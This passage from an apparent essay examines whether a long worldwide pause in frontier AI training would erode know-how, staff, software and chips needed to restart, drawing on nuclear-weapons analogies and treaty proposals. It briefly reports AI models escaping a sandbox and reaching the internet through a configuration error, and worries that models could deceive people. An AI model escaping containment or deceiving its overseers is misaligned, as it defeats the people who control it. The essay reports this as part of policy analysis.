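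In another respect, the lag may exaggerate the difficulty. Most open-weight developers have less computing power than the companies they are chasing, so some of the four months reflects a shortage of chips rather than of knowledge. The leaders also keep improving their models, whereas a restart team would be trying to reach a fixed level of capability. The lag therefore sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for how long a restart would take.

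A direct test would compare teams that differ only in what they know. Researchers could give four teams the same chips and ask each to match a particular model. Two teams would consist of people who had trained large models before, and two of good programmers who had not. One team of each kind would get a company's internal records, and the others would have only published material. The results would show how much the records and the experience each helped. To imitate a halt, researchers could add a fifth team of veterans who had been away from the field for several years.

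The organizers would have to decide whether teams could use existing AI models for distillation or programming help. Access to these models could completely change the result, so it would be best to run the test with and without it.

At Olmo's scale this would be affordable. If each team needed $2.75 million for a successful run and spent ten times that on experiments and failures, five teams would use about $150 million of computing. That is a lot for a university but less than the package reported for that one researcher. The allowance for experiments is a guess, although Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* mentions that research and development can take ten times as much computing as the final run. The test would still miss any problem that appears only in the largest runs, where experience is probably most valuable.

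Nobody seems to have tested whether people without experience could build a frontier AI model from public information alone, as Livermore's Nth Country Experiment did for weapons design. Several projects have tested part of this. Meta worked from OpenAI's paper, but its team already knew how to train large models. EleutherAI had less experience and money, but it never reached GPT-3's size, and it is unclear whether it could have done so with enough chips. The makers of small models like Puro-2B can now choose among several complete recipes, but the models they are copying are far below the frontier. All of these teams worked while the field was active, so they could ask questions of people who had recently trained a model.

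## What a long pause in frontier AI would erode

People use the word "pause" for delays of very different lengths. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training for days or weeks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down enough to gain a year or two, and a group of researchers has drafted a treaty that might last for decades. Of these, only the treaty would last long enough for engineers to retire and machines to wear out.

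### Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). An unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed-off environment where the company runs experimental systems. OpenAI said it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

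A second pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its frontier models and stopped using them internally. It restarted both on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a common program for compressing data, as The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes the offline systems the company now uses for this training.

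Anthropic delayed an earlier stage, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's 30 November announcement that the company had put off pretraining its next model "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Anthropic wanted time to protect its model weights better and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it to help build better ones.

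Anthropic continued smaller experiments, and dozens of its engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). More than 100 other employees were to follow. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the security work by January.

Outsiders can't check any of this. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the delay, and that it released two new models in November. The post still concludes that something was delayed, because Anthropic had mentioned the delay in its share-offering prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The effect may have been small in any case. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives an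 estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose model implies that a six-week delay in pretraining puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if research continues. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low.

These pauses are far too short to reveal much about forgetting. If 15% of a company's staff leave each year, about 2% leave in six weeks and 0.5% in 11 days. The company risks its competitive position much more than its know-how. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

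### Slowing down for two years or stopping for decades

In September, Amodei argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. He added in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing did not mean halting training. He wanted outside evaluators working within each company, and limits on speed that the companies and eventually governments would agree on. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

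Under his plan, the teams would keep training frontier models and so keep most of their skill. They might have fewer large runs to learn from, and new engineers could wait longer to see their first one.

Two years without any frontier training would be a real halt, and Lifland favours something closer to that. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing the race. The plan therefore depends on being able to restart. Lifland also thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown rather than one or two.

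The longest proposed pause comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in California that has long warned that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and inspectors would monitor them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. The restrictions would last until researchers had been solving alignment problems for years, which might take decades.

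The treaty would also restrict research on better ways to build general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think it necessary, because the number of operations needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. After four more years at that rate, a training run at the treaty's limit would match one about 80 times as large today, which is more than Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5's training compute. Existing models would stay in use, and work on narrow applications such as self-driving cars could continue.

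The limit is low by current standards. Even the largest Olmo model would have been slightly over it.

### What would remain after two years and after twenty

The table gives rough judgements, since nobody has measured any of this. They apply to a pause in which frontier training stops everywhere but companies keep running the models they have.

| What a restart needs | After a few weeks | After two years | After twenty years |
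|---|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | Intact | Rusty | Weak, except in people who did related work |
| Teams | Intact | Many groups have lost members | A restart has to form new ones |
| Training software | Runs as before | Runs on the old machines | Needs rewriting for new machines |
| Data | Intact | Slightly dated | Readable if someone kept copying it, but very dated |
| Chips in service | Intact | Mostly working | Nearly all replaced or scrapped |
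| Chip factories and suppliers | Unaffected | Kept busy by other customers | Healthy or gone, depending on the treaty |
| Model weights | Intact | Intact | Intact if someone kept copying them |

The loss of staff is the easiest part to estimate. If 15% of a team leaves each year and the company replaces nobody, the fraction left after n years is 0.85ⁿ. A team of 200 would have about 145 people left after two years (72%), 39 after ten (20%) and 8 after twenty (4%).

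Small groups suffer sooner. If people leave independently, a close group of five has only a 20% chance of still being complete after two years. If just three people understand some part of the system, the chance that all three will have gone after ten years is slightly more than 50%. Los Alamos had to stop making plutonium pits because it lacked a few safety engineers.

Real departures would be less regular. Some researchers joined these companies to build the next model and might leave once they could not. If a third of the team left in the first year and 10% of the rest in each later year, 60% would remain after two years, fewer than in the first example, but 26% would remain after ten. Most companies would also hire some replacements. They could learn whatever the existing staff still did every day, but nobody could show them a full-size training run.

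### Why departures overstate the loss

Someone who leaves a team can often come back, as Rocketdyne's retired F-1 staff were willing to do. Most AI researchers are younger than those retirees were, and a 30-year-old at the start of a twenty-year pause would be 50 at the end. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research, so former researchers would also be fairly easy to find. If a third of those who left in the first example returned, the team would have 46% of its original members after ten years and 36% after twenty.

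How much expertise the field lost would depend heavily on how widely the pause applied. When one company pauses alone, the people who leave can join its rivals and keep practising, so the company loses their skill but the field does not. The same is true of countries. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Under a worldwide treaty, there would be no rival to join, and people who left would move to ordinary software, finance, or the kinds of AI that the treaty allowed.

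A worldwide halt would help returning staff in one respect, because the best methods would still be the ones they remembered, although the chips would probably be different. Normally, a researcher who leaves AI for ten years comes back to a field that has replaced most of what she knew.

Calling people back restores individual expertise more easily than working relationships. Like inventors who have lost a close collaborator, people returning to a new organization would need time to learn whose judgement to trust. They could at least explain old records to one another. An engineer may have forgotten why the team changed a setting in 2026, but she might remember when she reads the log, which would mean much less to someone who had not been there.

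### How software, data and chips would age

Even perfectly stored training code can become unusable, because it depends on many other programs that keep changing and parts of it suit only certain chips. New versions of Nvidia's programming tools, for example, eventually stop supporting its older chips. A team that stopped for two years could probably switch its old machines back on and continue. After twenty years, most of those machines would no longer work, and the team would have to adapt the code to hardware its programmers had never seen. The makers of the RS-25 rocket engine had similar trouble with its controller.

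Model weights should stay usable longer than training code, because the program that runs them is short and a programmer could rewrite it for a new chip. Somebody would have a commercial reason to do this as long as people kept using existing models. They would also maintain the software used for both running and training models, such as the programs that manage a cluster. But no customer would need the software that recovers a huge training run after a chip fails.

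The company could preserve its training text by copying it to new disks before the old ones fail, but the text would still go out of date, and a model trained on it would contain no information about the years of the pause. The company could add newer text, but existing models would have generated much of it. The problems used in reinforcement learning may go out of date faster, because some depend on other software or websites, and a program has to mark the answers.

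Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, often because newer chips do the same work more cheaply, even though the old ones still run. Most chips in service would therefore survive a two-year pause. Hardly any would still be useful after twenty years, so a restart would depend on whether factories had kept making new ones.

Those factories are the part of the industry that most resembles the Y-12 plant. A single company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the leading AI chips, and it relies on lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Making a chip takes hundreds of steps, and engineers adjust them continually to reduce the number of faulty chips. A factory that closed for ten years would surely lose some unrecorded knowledge, and so would its suppliers.

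A pause in training would not necessarily close the chip factories, however. Companies would still need chips to run existing models, and the same factories make processors for phones and computers. Lockheed similarly kept its ability to build the C-5 by maintaining aircraft already in service. The MIRI treaty also lets production continue, with inspectors tracking the new chips. A fall in orders might slow the development of better factories, but a team restarting training would still have somewhere to buy chips.

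Scher and colleagues considered a harsher version in which governments decommissioned both existing chips and the industry that supplies them. They thought a country might then need a decade or more to build what it needed. The estimate is rough, since nobody has dismantled this industry before, but a decade is much longer than a restart team would probably need to recover lost software or retrain its staff.

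### What people would keep practising

As long as customers used existing models, engineers would have to keep large clusters running, spread each model's work over many chips and find out why a machine had slowed down. These tasks made up much of what Meta's team struggled with in 2022.

Safety work would preserve a different set of skills. Alignment researchers test models for bad behaviour, retrain them on a small scale and try to work out what happens inside them. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so these researchers should have plenty to do. An engineer whom Anthropic has moved from capabilities to safety probably still uses many of the same tools. Safety work during a pause would be much like stockpile stewardship at the weapons laboratories.

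Small training runs would keep people in practice at preparing data, choosing settings and reading the measurements. The MIRI treaty would still let them train a model almost as large as Olmo's, for about $2.5 million at Olmo's prices. But inspectors would allow only approved methods, and the largest permitted run would be less than a sixtieth the size of Epoch's figure for GPT-5. Some problems appear only in the largest runs, and after ten years most of the staff would never have worked on one, like weapons designers who had never seen a test.

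AI researchers returning from a pause would find out about their mistakes much sooner than American nuclear weapons designers, who have not been able to learn from explosive tests since 1992. The researchers could start a large training run, and the training loss would show within hours or days if something was badly wrong. A failed run would waste money and chip time, but the team could go back to a checkpoint and try again.

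Research would recover more slowly than engineering. The treaty deliberately stops people from looking for better methods, so for decades nobody would learn which ideas are worth an expensive experiment. A restart team might therefore repeat the last successful training run fairly easily but find it much harder to restore the old pace of progress. German science departments had the same difficulty after losing their scientists.

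### Models that help to rebuild their successors

Unlike Fogbank or the F-1, a trained model can be stored exactly and copied, so a long pause would put at risk the ability to train a better one.

A stored model could help with that too. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code added to the company's software that May. Amodei attributes the faster progress since the summer mainly to AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. A restart team could ask such a model to explain old code, adapt it to new chips or suggest why a run had failed. Some of what experienced engineers know is now in the model's weights, without anyone having had to interview them.

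A company expecting a long pause could go further and train a model on its internal records, including logs, failed experiments and staff discussions. A reader of Rocketdyne's volumes on the F-1 had to know which one to open, but a model could answer a newcomer's question directly and cite the supporting record. It could not report an accidental factor that nobody had recorded, such as the impurity in Fogbank, but it might help design experiments to find it.

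Such a model could give only limited guidance for a restart. Amodei wrote in November 2026, in a passage that Lifland quotes, that AI was not yet capable of building its own successor without any human intervention or understanding. If a model were stored that year, its knowledge of chips and software would date from 2026, and the people using it would have to judge whether its advice still applied. They might also have reason not to trust it with the restart if governments had imposed the pause because they feared that such models could deceive people. Scher and colleagues doubt that companies could safely rely on early human-level AI even to do alignment research.

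Using AI can also weaken the human skill needed to check it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop. But the drop appeared within a few months, and among experienced doctors.

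Programmers may also learn less when they use AI for unfamiliar work. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes an experiment in which 52 programmers worked with a software library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the assistant for explanations learned more than those who let it do the work. Weapons designers worried about the same effect on younger colleagues who relied on computer codes.

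Neither experiment involved people who train frontier models, and both were short. They do suggest that counting the staff who remain could make a company look better prepared than it is. If engineers mostly approve code that a model has written, their own skills may be fading before any pause begins. This would do little harm if they could use the same model when work restarted, but it could do a great deal of harm if the treaty banned AI help with restricted research, because the team would then need the skills it had stopped using.

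### Could a long pause become permanent?

The best argument that a long pause could erode the ability to build frontier AI applies MacKenzie and Spinardi's reasoning about weapons. People learn to run very large training jobs by taking part in them, so a worldwide ban would stop new people from learning. After twenty or thirty years, nearly all the old team would have left, and many would have retired. The chips would be gone, the code would no longer run, and the people still in related jobs would have come to depend on AI assistants. A restart team could perhaps cope with any one of these losses, but it would face them all at once. If the treaty had also closed the chip factories, the team would have to wait a decade or more before it could even practise.

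A lack of funding and political support could prolong the loss. The United States did not return to the Moon for decades, although Rocketdyne thought it could make the Apollo engines again at a reasonable price. A restarted AI program would have to pay for its first large training run long before it earned anything, at a time when such runs were widely seen as dangerous. Companies would also have found other uses for their data centres and electricity.

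Even after a long pause, a restart team with chips and comparable funding could probably rebuild frontier AI in no more than the nine years it took to get from the transformer to the frontier models of 2026. The team would know from the start that the work could be done, and would have published recipes, open-weight models and probably much faster ordinary computers. This comparison is a little optimistic, because thousands of people and a growing chip industry worked on the problem throughout those nine years.

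Copying is also quick while the field is active, with open-weight developers only months behind the leaders. This makes a cheap restart very likely after a two-year pause, when nearly everyone would still be available and most of the machines would still work. It is weaker evidence about a pause of decades, because the developers who are copying today are in constant practice.

Scher and colleagues want the pause, but they effectively believe that restarting would be easy. They worry that a country with AI chips could break the treaty and build superintelligence quickly. Their demand for research limits, inspections and interviews with scientists would make little sense if the knowledge were about to disappear by itself. They expect a long delay only in a world without the chips, and they attribute it to the time needed to build the infrastructure, not to forgotten knowledge.

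### Making a pause hard to break without making it permanent

A government that wants to be able to resume AI development will want the know-how to survive, but one that fears cheating will want it to disappear, since whatever shortens an authorized restart also helps a country that restarts in secret. Supporters of nuclear disarmament face the same problem with weapons scientists.

A secret restart might take little time if chips were available. About 60,000 chips of the kind used in the largest Olmo run, working at the same efficiency, could complete a training run of GPT-5's estimated size in 56 days. Earlier experiments would add time, but if the staff were in practice and the old code still worked, other countries might have only months to notice and respond. Scher and colleagues recognize that keeping the chips may leave too little time. They accept the risk because they want people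 to go on using existing AI, and they rely on inspectors to know where the chips are and what they are being used for.

Rules on publication would affect how quickly anyone could restart. If companies published their full training methods before a pause, both a permitted restart and a secret violation would be easier. If the treaty banned publication and the companies kept no archive, only the staff would hold the knowledge, and it would be lost with them. A compromise would be to seal each company's records so that several governments could open them only together. The archive would need very good security, since one theft would defeat the purpose of sealing it. Someone would also need to train a small model from it every few years, so that any missing files necessary for training were discovered before the restart.

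If governments made companies delete the weights of their closed models, a restart team would lose less than a year of progress, because it could begin with an open-weight model. The best open-weight models are not far behind the closed ones, and people all over the world have copies of them. Deletion would set the team back much further if developers had stopped releasing open weights several years before the pause. Sealing the weights instead would preserve them for a later restart, but researchers could do less safety work in the meantime.

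Governments could keep AI staff together by employing them as inspectors and safety researchers, which would preserve their skill and make them easier to monitor. Dismissing them would speed up the loss of skill, but a country planning to cheat might hire them. After the Soviet Union broke up, Western governments paid its weapons scientists to do civilian research partly for that reason. The treaty's inspectors would need a list of capable researchers to interview, and a team authorized to restart development could later recruit from it.

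Negotiators could control the loss of skill more precisely by adjusting the size of permitted training runs. Lowering the upper limit from 10²⁴ to 10²² operations would leave engineers with only very small models to practise on, so their skill with larger systems would fade sooner. Governments could instead keep the limit and allow one supervised team to repeat an old full-size run every few years, with no new methods. That team would stay ready and could train others when the pause ended, while everyone else slowly lost the skill. A cheating government would most want to recruit members of this team, so the treaty would probably have to require that they come from several countries and that the machines be kept somewhere no single government controlled.
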